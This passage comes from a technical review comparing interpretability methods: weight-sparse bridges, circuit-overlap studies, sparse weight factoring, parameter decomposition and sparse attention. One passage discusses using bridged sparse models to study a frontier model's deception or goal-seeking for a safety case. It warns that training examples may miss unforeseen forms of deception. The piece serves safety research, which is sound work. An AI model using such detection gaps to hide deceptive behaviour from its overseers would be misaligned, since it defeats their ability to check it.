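Part of this success follows from how Gao and colleagues trained the bridges. On a single-quoted string, translating all of the sparse model's channels should give dense activations that lead to a single quote, because training with one of the hybrid losses encourages this. The steering test also shows that one channel, which a person picked for its apparent meaning, carries enough of the difference to change the dense model's prediction.

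This is evidence about a direction in the dense model, not about a circuit. Researchers can often find such directions without a sparse model, for instance by subtracting the dense model's average activations on double-quoted strings from its averages on single-quoted ones. Gao and colleagues don't compare their bridge with this method or with an SAE trained on the dense model. They also don't report whether the steering disturbs other predictions. Their graphs include a reference line labelled "random", but they don't explain in the caption whether it represents random guessing or steering in a random direction. Steering in a random direction would be a useful control, since a large enough push in any direction can make an unlikely token more likely.

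Gao and colleagues also report results for only one node in each of two tasks, out of twenty, and don't say how many nodes they tried, so we can't tell how often the method works. Nodes picked from pruned circuits may play a different role in the full model, since Drori found that some nodes change roles when the rest of the model is switched off. That risk is smaller here because Gao and colleagues also show what the two channels respond to in ordinary code.

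A stricter experiment would test the connections by steering an early channel in the dense model, using the encoders to read the later channels, and checking whether they change as the sparse model's weights predict. If they did across many channels and tasks, the sparse circuit would describe how the dense model gets from one step to the next. Drori trained sparse models with bridges and released code for doing so, but didn't use the bridges in any experiment and later regretted the added complexity.

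Nobody has measured whether the bridges make the sparse model harder to understand. Matching a dense model at every sublayer could force the sparse model to spread concepts over more channels than it otherwise would. Drori expects that models trained without bridges would have given essentially the same results.

### Do sparse and dense models find the same tokens hard?

Bridges force a sparse model to resemble a particular dense one. If weight-sparse and dense models computed in similar ways on their own, researchers could learn about dense models from sparse ones without a bridge. Gao and colleagues hope that both kinds of model share circuit motifs, patterns of computation that recur across models of different sizes.

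Preliminary evidence comes from comparing the prediction losses of a sparse and a dense model on individual tokens. The losses were strongly correlated, about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random seeds. The two kinds of model therefore predict largely the same tokens well and the same tokens poorly.

But much of the difficulty of predicting a token comes from the text. Any competent model should find the colon after `while True` easy to predict and a newly invented variable name hard. Suppose this shared difficulty varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 2 nats, and each model adds its own independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. The per-token losses of two such models would have a correlation of 0.94, even if the models worked in completely different ways.

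The comparison with two dense models is more informative because it shows that sparse weights don't make a model's errors unusual. Still, two dense models can make similar errors with different circuits. The sparse bracket circuit led to the prediction that very long nested lists would cause mistakes, and dense models do fail on them, which is a more specific sign of similarity.

### Comparing circuits for Lean proofs

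Sheng and Fu compared the circuits themselves. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. They used four simple tasks and five compound ones. In one simple task, the model has proofs of p and q and must combine them into a proof of "p and q". In one compound task, it must prove "(p and q) or r" without a proof of r, so it must combine the proofs of p and q and then choose the left side of the "or".

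The models are either dense or have 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of their weights set to zero. After supervised training and reinforcement learning, all of them solve more than 93 percent of the problems, so the sparse models aren't weaker here. The main comparison is between the dense model and the one that is 75 percent sparse.

To measure how much two circuits overlap, Sheng and Fu take the ten highest-ranked items from each and calculate

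overlap = items in both lists / items in at least one list

If two lists of ten share eight items, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. If they share three, it is 3/17, or 0.18.

Whether the dense and sparse models appear to use mostly the same attention heads depends on how the ranking breaks ties. Sheng and Fu rank heads by the number of circuit connections that pass through them, and many heads tie. Their standard rule puts tied heads in numerical order, so both lists tend to include the heads that come first. On prompts that both models solved, the overlap between the two circuits was 0.666 under this rule, but it fell to 0.028, or about half a head out of ten, when they broke ties at random.

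They also compared groups of connections, sorted by layer, by the types of component they join, and by whether those components also appear in the circuits for simpler tasks. The random baseline below draws groups according to their importance in each model:

| Models compared | Overlap | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dense and 25% zeros | 0.287 | 0.215 |
| Dense and 50% zeros | 0.326 | 0.186 |
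| Dense and 75% zeros | 0.163 | 0.155 |
| Dense and 90% zeros | 0.167 | 0.109 |
| Two dense models, different seeds | 0.363 | – |
| Two models with 75% zeros, different seeds | 0.549 | – |

At 75 percent zeros, the level used for the main comparison, the overlap with the dense model is barely above chance. The overlap is more clearly above chance at the other three levels, so the main comparison is the least favourable of the four. Two dense models that differ only in their random seed have an overlap of just 0.363, so there is little reason to expect a sparse model to come close to 1. The model with 50 percent zeros has an overlap of 0.326 with the dense model, nearly as high as the overlap between the two dense models.

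Low overlap is also weak evidence that two models compute differently, because the heads in a layer have no natural order. Swapping heads 5 and 80, along with their weights, changes which numbers appear in the list but not what the model does. Two separately trained models could run the same algorithm in differently numbered heads and score no better than chance. This may be why a further analysis of individual weights found a head overlap of 0.006, compared with 0.005 for random choices, and no overlap between the most important weights. Comparing groups of connections avoids this problem within a layer, but it still counts a step as different if one model performs it a layer later.

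On one proof task, Sheng and Fu traced paths through the dense model and the 75-percent model that were similar in outline. Both models read information from the proof, use attention to select and move it, and then raise the logits of the correct proof step, but they use different components to do so. We can't conclude much from such a general similarity, because most transformers that solved the task would probably have to do something like this.

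The study provides little evidence about models as sparse as OpenAI's, because even its sparsest model keeps 1 weight in 10. At the main pruning threshold, the circuits contain about 42,000 nodes on average, a quarter of those available. The models also depend heavily on the format of their training data. The best ones solved about 96 percent of ordinary problems but at most 3 percent when Sheng and Fu added more distractors, relabelled the problem or put the goal first. Some of the similarities and differences between the circuits may therefore reflect the format rather than the proofs.

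(Sheng and Fu also write about "bridge nodes", which have nothing to do with OpenAI's bridges. They are the nodes in a compound task's circuit that don't appear in the circuits for its simpler parts.)

A better comparison would match components by what they do, for example by whether ablating them damages the same predictions. A bridge is another way to match them, because its encoder and decoder specify which direction in the dense model corresponds to each sparse channel.

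### Bridging a single behaviour

Gao and colleagues suggest using bridged models to study interference weights. If two directions are connected in the dense model but the matching channels in the sparse model are not, the dense connection could be interference. Turner and colleagues have since studied interference in a tiny dense transformer using transcoders instead, so a bridge isn't essential.

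Gao and colleagues' more ambitious proposal is to train a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important behaviour of a frontier model, such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking, because a sparse copy of the whole model would take far too much compute. This wouldn't explain the whole frontier model, but they think it could contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

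How much compute this would save is unclear, because a narrow behaviour can involve a wide range of activations. A model may refuse requests about chemistry, hacking or hundreds of other subjects, and on each prompt its residual stream also contains information about the subject, language and grammar. The matching loss covers the entire stream, so the sparse model would have to reproduce much of this information even though researchers are studying only the refusal. They could limit the loss to directions that affect refusal, but the two models would then have to agree on less of the computation.

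The choice of training prompts is another difficulty. Drori's pruned circuits often learned to use the wrong name in a sentence because the prompts didn't distinguish the wrong rule from the right one. A sparse model trained on known examples of deception could likewise match the dense model on all of them and miss a form of deception that the examples don't include. Matching activations throughout the model makes this less likely than matching answers alone, but a safety case would depend on the forms of deception that nobody thought to include.

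In November 2025, OpenAI named extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models as one of two ways forward, partly because dense models are cheaper to deploy. Gao and colleagues still describe the results on dense models as preliminary in their 2026 conference abstract. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a weight-sparse bridge for refusal, deception or any similar behaviour.

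The most similar work is *Circuit Distillation* (2025), which trains a student model to copy part of a teacher's internal computation on one task. It pairs attention heads in the two models when ablating them has similar effects, then trains the student's heads to produce activations with a similar structure. On two tasks, tracking objects and reasoning about what other people believe, this worked better than training the student to copy the teacher's answers, and it changed only 11 to 15 percent of the student's heads. But researchers must find the teacher's circuit before they can use this method, whereas a bridge is meant to help them find circuits such as those for refusal or deception in a frontier model.

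## Making a trained dense model sparse without training from scratch

A bridge explains a dense model through a second, sparse one. Other researchers have tried to make the trained dense model itself sparse, so they don't need to pretrain a second model or translate between the two. Yan and colleagues rewrite its weight matrices as products of two sparse matrices. Braun and colleagues split the weights into simple components and look for the few that matter on each token. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tune a model until its attention heads link very few pairs of tokens. These methods make different things sparse, so their circuit sizes can't be compared directly.

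### Two sparse matrices in place of one

Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD), which Yan and colleagues published in August 2026, approximates a dense matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. The objective is to

minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖², with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together

where h is the vector of activations that enters the matrix, averaged over a sample of text. Each column of A pairs with one row of B to form a unit. The unit adds up some of the inputs, weighted by its column of A, and writes the resulting number to some of the outputs, weighted by its row of B. These units are the nodes of the circuit, and their nonzero weights are its edges.

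As an invented example, suppose W connects four inputs to four outputs through 16 nonzero weights:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Input 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| Input 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Input 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

The second row of W is twice the first, and the fourth is three times the third, so two units reproduce W exactly. One computes input 1 + 2 × input 2 and writes the result to the outputs with weights 1, 2, −1 and 3. The other computes input 3 + 3 × input 4 and writes with weights 2, 1, 1 and −1. A has 4 nonzero entries and B has 8, so 12 weights replace 16. If the inputs are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the first unit's activation is 3 and the outputs are 3, 6, −3 and 9. The second unit's activation is 0, so a circuit for this input needs only the first unit and its six edges.

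Real matrices don't factor so neatly, so SWD has to leave something out, and it uses the sample of text to choose what. Suppose the budget has room for only one of two weights, 2 and 1, which lead to different outputs. If the larger weight's input is usually 0.1 and the smaller weight's input is usually 3, dropping the larger weight usually changes its output by only 0.2, while dropping the smaller one changes its output by 3. It is therefore better to drop the larger weight, even though the matrix alone would suggest dropping the smaller one.

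Finding the best sparse factors is computationally intractable, so Yan and colleagues use an approximate algorithm from research on compressing models. It improves A while holding B fixed, then B while holding A fixed, and discards small entries along the way. For a single matrix, this requires no training of the language model or of a second network. Another version uses no text and only tries to match W. It stays closer to the original weights, but the version that uses text harms the model's predictions less when the factors are very sparse.

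The result has sparse weights but not sparse activations. A transcoder feature is inactive on most tokens, whereas an SWD unit's activation is a weighted sum with no threshold, so it is almost never exactly zero. Another weakness is the choice of coordinates, because a unit with a sparse write vector affects few residual channels, but individual channels in a dense model have no special meaning. In OpenAI's sparse training, the model can learn to represent concepts in a way that suits the channels, while SWD has to use the channels of a dense model that is already trained.

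### Fewer edges than a transcoder at equal loss

In their first experiments, Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix per model, the output matrix of a single MLP. They mainly compared circuits whose replacements had nearly the same effect on prediction loss, with a tolerance of 0.001 nats. SWD reached this point with less than 1 percent as much text as the transcoders, which they trained in two widths:

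| Model | Change in loss, SWD | Change in loss, transcoders | Tokens, SWD | Tokens, transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.0009 | 0.0005 and 0.0010 | 16,384 | 2.0 million |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0007 | 0.0015 and 0.0012 | 2,048 | 25.2 million |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.0004 | 0.0004 and 0.0007 | 2,048 | 134.2 and 67.1 million |

(One of the transcoders for the 27-billion-parameter model falls slightly outside the tolerance.)

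To find a circuit, they ranked the units by a gradient estimate of their effect on the task, kept the top ones, and fixed the rest at their average over the task's training prompts. The GPT-2 tests used the greater-than task, the Mary-and-John task, a pronoun task, and a task of filling in an argument's name in a Python function's documentation. They left greater-than out of the Qwen tests because the answers don't fit in one token. SWD reached the same levels of sufficiency and necessity with fewer edges than the transcoders in all three model families, and generally with fewer units too.

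Even before any search for a circuit, SWD has fewer edges per unit than a transcoder. A transcoder feature for GPT-2 Small's 3,072-by-768 output matrix has 3,840 weights. At the sparsity that matched the transcoders' loss, SWD has half as many nonzero weights as the original matrix, spread over 768 units, or 1,536 per unit on average. At the sparser setting, it averages 768 per unit. With equal numbers of units, the transcoder would have 2.5 or 5 times as many edges as SWD, depending on the setting.

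Sparse vectors account for much of the fifteenfold difference between the greater-than circuit with 12,303 edges and the transcoder circuit with 184,320. If the first circuit's units were of average size, it had about 16 of them, compared with 48 transcoder features. Sparse vectors would then account for a factor of 5, and the smaller number of units for a factor of 3.

It is less clear whether the factor of 5 reflects a simpler computation, because many of the transcoder's edges are probably too weak to matter, as in OpenAI's dense baseline. A fairer comparison would zero the transcoder's smallest weights, retrain the others, and then count the remaining edges.

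Yan and colleagues checked that the advantage doesn't come from factoring alone. They factored the GPT-2 matrix exactly, once with the standard singular value decomposition and ten times with random directions. Both methods produce units with dense vectors, and their circuits needed more edges than SWD's. But both were competitive with SWD in the number of units needed on the Mary-and-John task. When random directions do about as well as carefully chosen ones on this measure, a small number of units is weak evidence that the units are the right ones.

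The choice of a single matrix also matters, because transcoders normally replace a whole MLP. When Yan and colleagues replaced a whole MLP in GPT-2 Small, the results were more mixed. SWD still often needed fewer edges to reach the same necessity, but the transcoder was competitive on several measures of sufficiency and unit count.

All these tests leave the rest of the model working, so if a task hardly depends on the chosen matrix, almost any circuit inside it will seem sufficient. With the version that uses no text, three units preserved 96 percent of the score on the documentation task. The task may depend on those three units, or it may depend mostly on the other 47 matrices.

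### What the units respond to

There is little evidence about whether a person can understand SWD's units. Yan and colleagues examined six units with high scores on the greater-than task, out of 9,208 candidates. For each unit, they had the language model GPT-5.5 summarise what the 20 passages with the strongest activations had in common. Four units responded to numbers, years or measurements, one to punctuation, and one to names of species. But the sample had only 2,048 tokens, and many of the quoted passages are about lobsters, so the labels might not hold on more varied text.

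Unlike transcoders, SWD can also factor attention matrices. In one head of GPT-2 Small, removing a single query unit redirected most of the attention to the first word of the prompt. Yan and colleagues chose this example as the clearest response among 2,160 combinations of prompt, head and pair of units, so it doesn't show what usually happens. They don't compare the readability of their units with that of transcoder features or of neurons in a weight-sparse model. They also warn that the factors aren't unique, so a different text sample, starting point or sparsity could produce different units and therefore a different circuit.

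### All 48 matrices of GPT-2 Small

The most direct comparison with OpenAI's approach comes from replacing every attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small at once. Small errors then accumulate from layer to layer, and the loss was 3.90 after factoring. Yan and colleagues repaired much of this by fine-tuning the nonzero values on ordinary text while keeping all the zeros in place. For comparison, they trained a model of the same dimensions from scratch with OpenAI's method:

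| | Factored and fine-tuned | Weight-sparse from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | 26.77 million | 26.77 million |
| Prediction loss | 3.44 | 3.45 |
| Training tokens | 20.6 million | 2.884 billion |

The factored model needed about 140 times fewer tokens to reach the same loss. Its circuits were about as small as the weight-sparse model's on the greater-than and pronoun tasks. On the other two tasks, the weight-sparse model's circuits failed the necessity test, because removing them hardly lowered the score or raised it. The factored model's circuits passed the necessity test on all four tasks.

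These failures may come from the way Yan and colleagues searched for circuits. In the weight-sparse model, they allowed only MLP neurons into the circuit and left out attention and residual channels, which OpenAI's pruning includes. The two tasks the model failed are the Mary-and-John task, for which Wang and colleagues found a circuit made entirely of attention heads, and the documentation task, which comes from research on a transformer without MLPs. If attention does most of the computation for these tasks, removing neurons would do little harm, however clean the circuit is.

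The weight-sparse model was also much less sparse than OpenAI's. It kept 31.5 percent of its weights, compared with 0.1 percent in OpenAI's sparsest models. At that level, a neuron in a model of width 768 has about 480 connections, whereas OpenAI's circuits are readable because their neurons have a few dozen or fewer. Yan and colleagues also turned off activation sparsity, although Gao and colleagues had found that it improves the trade-off between loss and circuit size. And they measured the model partway through a 5-billion-token schedule, when the learning rate was still about three quarters of its base value. Finishing the schedule would probably have lowered the loss, although it would also have zeroed more weights.

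The token counts leave out the training of GPT-2 itself, whose capabilities the factored model inherits. That is the right way to count for someone who already has a dense model and wants to study it, but it doesn't mean that SWD could produce a model as sparse as OpenAI's with 140 times less compute. No experiment factored a whole model at 99 percent sparsity, and the loss of 3.90 at 68 percent suggests that much higher sparsity would seriously degrade the model.

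### Components that matter on only a few tokens

Parameter decomposition also rewrites a dense model's matrices as sums of simple parts, but it looks for parts that are rarely needed instead of parts with few connections. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun and colleagues write each matrix as

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a subcomponent that reads along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. Both vectors can be dense, and a matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate concepts in superposition.

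A second network predicts how important each subcomponent is on each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training then sets the subcomponent's strength somewhere between g and 1, sometimes at random and sometimes adversarially, and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. A subcomponent with a g of 1 therefore stays fully on, while one with a g of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. One further penalty pushes g towards 0, and another discourages subcomponents that matter on very many tokens.

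The method produced about 10,000 subcomponents that were used at least once across the 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer model. On an average token, 205 of them mattered. An attention subcomponent in this model has 1,536 weights and an MLP subcomponent has 3,840, so those 205 contain between about 315,000 and 787,000 weights. This is a compact description of the whole model's work on one token when measured by number of parts, but a large one when measured by edges.

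How well the subcomponents reproduce the model depends on which ones stay on:

| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Share of the original pretraining compute that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the important subcomponents in every layer therefore loses about as much capability as replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder. Braun and colleagues caution that this measure is only roughly comparable across models.

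The decomposition withstands a weak adversary but not a strong one. After the adversary had searched for harmful strengths for 20 steps, the average divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 nats. After 160 steps, it was 25 nats. Some failure is acceptable, because an adversary without limits can break even a faithful explanation. Whether this decomposition passes therefore depends on how strong an adversary the test should allow, which is a matter of judgement.

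Braun and colleagues also compared their method with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs. At equal sparsity, their subcomponents raised the loss less, whether they measured sparsity by active parts or active weights. The comparison was uneven because they had trained the subcomponents to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to imitate single layers. With matched training objectives, the subcomponents no longer had a clear lead, though the transcoders did worse when the test differed from their training.

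Larger transcoders tend to split a general feature into many specific ones, which is one reason few features recur from prompt to prompt. By contrast, when Braun and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, the number in use hardly changed. This is because the training rule discourages such splitting. If the method split one mechanism into many narrow versions, the versions marked as unimportant could still be switched on, and together they would distort the output.

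The method also finds attention mechanisms that span several heads. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both important on more than 96 percent of tokens, make several heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced that attention. A rarer query subcomponent matters mostly on verbs such as "is" after "it" or "there". Transcoder graphs treat attention patterns as given, so they can't describe either mechanism.

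### Does parameter decomposition work on larger models?

Results from two other groups are discouraging. Yan and colleagues applied the original method to one matrix of GPT-2 Small and trained for up to 1.6 billion tokens, but the loss never came close enough to the model's original loss for a fair comparison of circuits. They got a usable version only by training it to imitate the matrix's output, and its circuits had more edges than SWD's.

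Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested whether the components have recognisable meanings by asking a language model to find the odd one out among five passages. One component was active on four of the passages, and the fifth came from a different component. Random guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
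|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder variant | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Braun and colleagues | 37% | 20% | 22% |

Braun and colleagues had found their subcomponents about as readable as transcoder features in a similar test on their own small model, provided they ignored very low values of g. Cao and colleagues tried the same filter, but it didn't help on the two larger models. The comparison is still limited, because Cao and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method and decomposed only one matrix in each model, whereas Braun and colleagues had decomposed all their model's matrices together.

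The approach that did better combines the two traditions. An encoder much like a sparse autoencoder's finds features in the residual stream, and each feature switches one component of the weights on or off. Training evaluates the result at the matrix's output rather than at the model's final prediction. Cao and colleagues describe a transcoder as a special case of this scheme, in which the encoder vector determines both when a feature is active and what it reads. Their method learns the two separately. The distinction between explaining activations and explaining weights is therefore less sharp than the names suggest.

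Researchers used this method to split all 72 matrices of GPT-2 Small into 442,368 components and looked for the known mechanism behind the Mary-and-John task. They found components that respond to repeated names and others that pass this information to later heads. Removing one query component and one key component from the weights largely suppressed the attention of a head that helps the model avoid the repeated name. Some components were too general for the explanation, such as one that represented a token after any name rather than a token after "John".

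### Closing most of the links in attention

Draye and colleagues leave the weights dense and reduce the traffic between tokens. They put a gate on every link in every attention head. The gate between a token i and an earlier token j opens with probability

σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

where q and k are the head's usual query and key vectors and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. With a dot product of 3, the gate opens about 95 percent of the time, and with −6 about 0.2 percent. An open gate leaves the ordinary attention weight unchanged, while a closed one sets it to exactly zero. Since a head can close all its gates, it can also pass on nothing, and the fine-tuned GPT-2 largely stopped using the first token as a default place to look.

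Fine-tuning minimises the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit on the prediction loss. Training automatically puts more weight on prediction when the loss rises above the limit and closes more gates when it falls below.

| | GPT-2 Small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Limit on loss after | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of text, in tokens | 64 | 512 |
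| Training time on one H100 GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their limits, and the 7-billion-parameter model kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. A text of 64 tokens has 2,080 possible links per head, counting each token's link to itself, so keeping 0.22 percent leaves four or five. A loss increase of 0.02 to 0.04 is very small compared with the hundredfold or greater increase in compute that weight-sparse training requires. But this method makes less of the model interpretable, because the MLPs are as hard to read as before.

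The circuits that remain are much smaller. To copy a letter from earlier in a prompt, the original GPT-2 needed 61 attention heads to account for 90 percent of its preference for the right letter, and the fine-tuned one needed 9. Across several tasks and both models, the circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. An edge here is a link between two tokens in one head, not a weight, so the factor of 97 can't be compared with OpenAI's factor of 16. Much of the reduction in edges also follows from the training, because it closes more than 99 percent of links and so leaves few for any circuit to contain.

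Draye and colleagues ranked the heads and links separately for each prompt, so each circuit is specific to one prompt, unlike OpenAI's. Averaging the rankings over a task gave broadly similar results.

Sparse attention complements transcoders, whose graphs don't show which attention heads carry an edge. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on the original and fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 and traced the edges in ten graphs. Accounting for 90 percent of an edge took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16 times fewer links on average in the fine-tuned model. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five of its heads carried most of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original. The calculation took minutes instead of hours, because closed links don't have to be checked. They didn't repeat this on OLMo-7B, where training the transcoders would have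 taken too much compute.

### Does the sparse model still work like the original?

On the Mary-and-John and greater-than tasks, the most important heads in the original and fine-tuned GPT-2 overlapped by about 40 to 50 percent. This comparison is more meaningful than the one between Sheng and Fu's separately trained models, because fine-tuning starts from the original's heads and keeps their numbering. But whether 40 to 50 percent is high depends on how many heads were counted as most important. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so two random lists would share about 14 percent of their entries if each contained 20 heads, and about 42 percent if each contained 60.

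For individual links, the overlap was low, at 5 to 10 percent, but higher than the 2 to 5 percent for randomly matched heads. Fine-tuning evidently did more than delete the links the original model wasn't using.

Draye and colleagues argue that dense models spread simple behaviours over more parts than necessary, and they want fine-tuning to reorganise the computation into fewer. A circuit from the fine-tuned model therefore explains that model. It may suggest what to look for in the original, but researchers would have to test the suggestion there, as with any other sparse model. This limitation matters less if the fine-tuned model can replace the original, which is realistic when the loss increases this little but out of the question for OpenAI's weight-sparse models.
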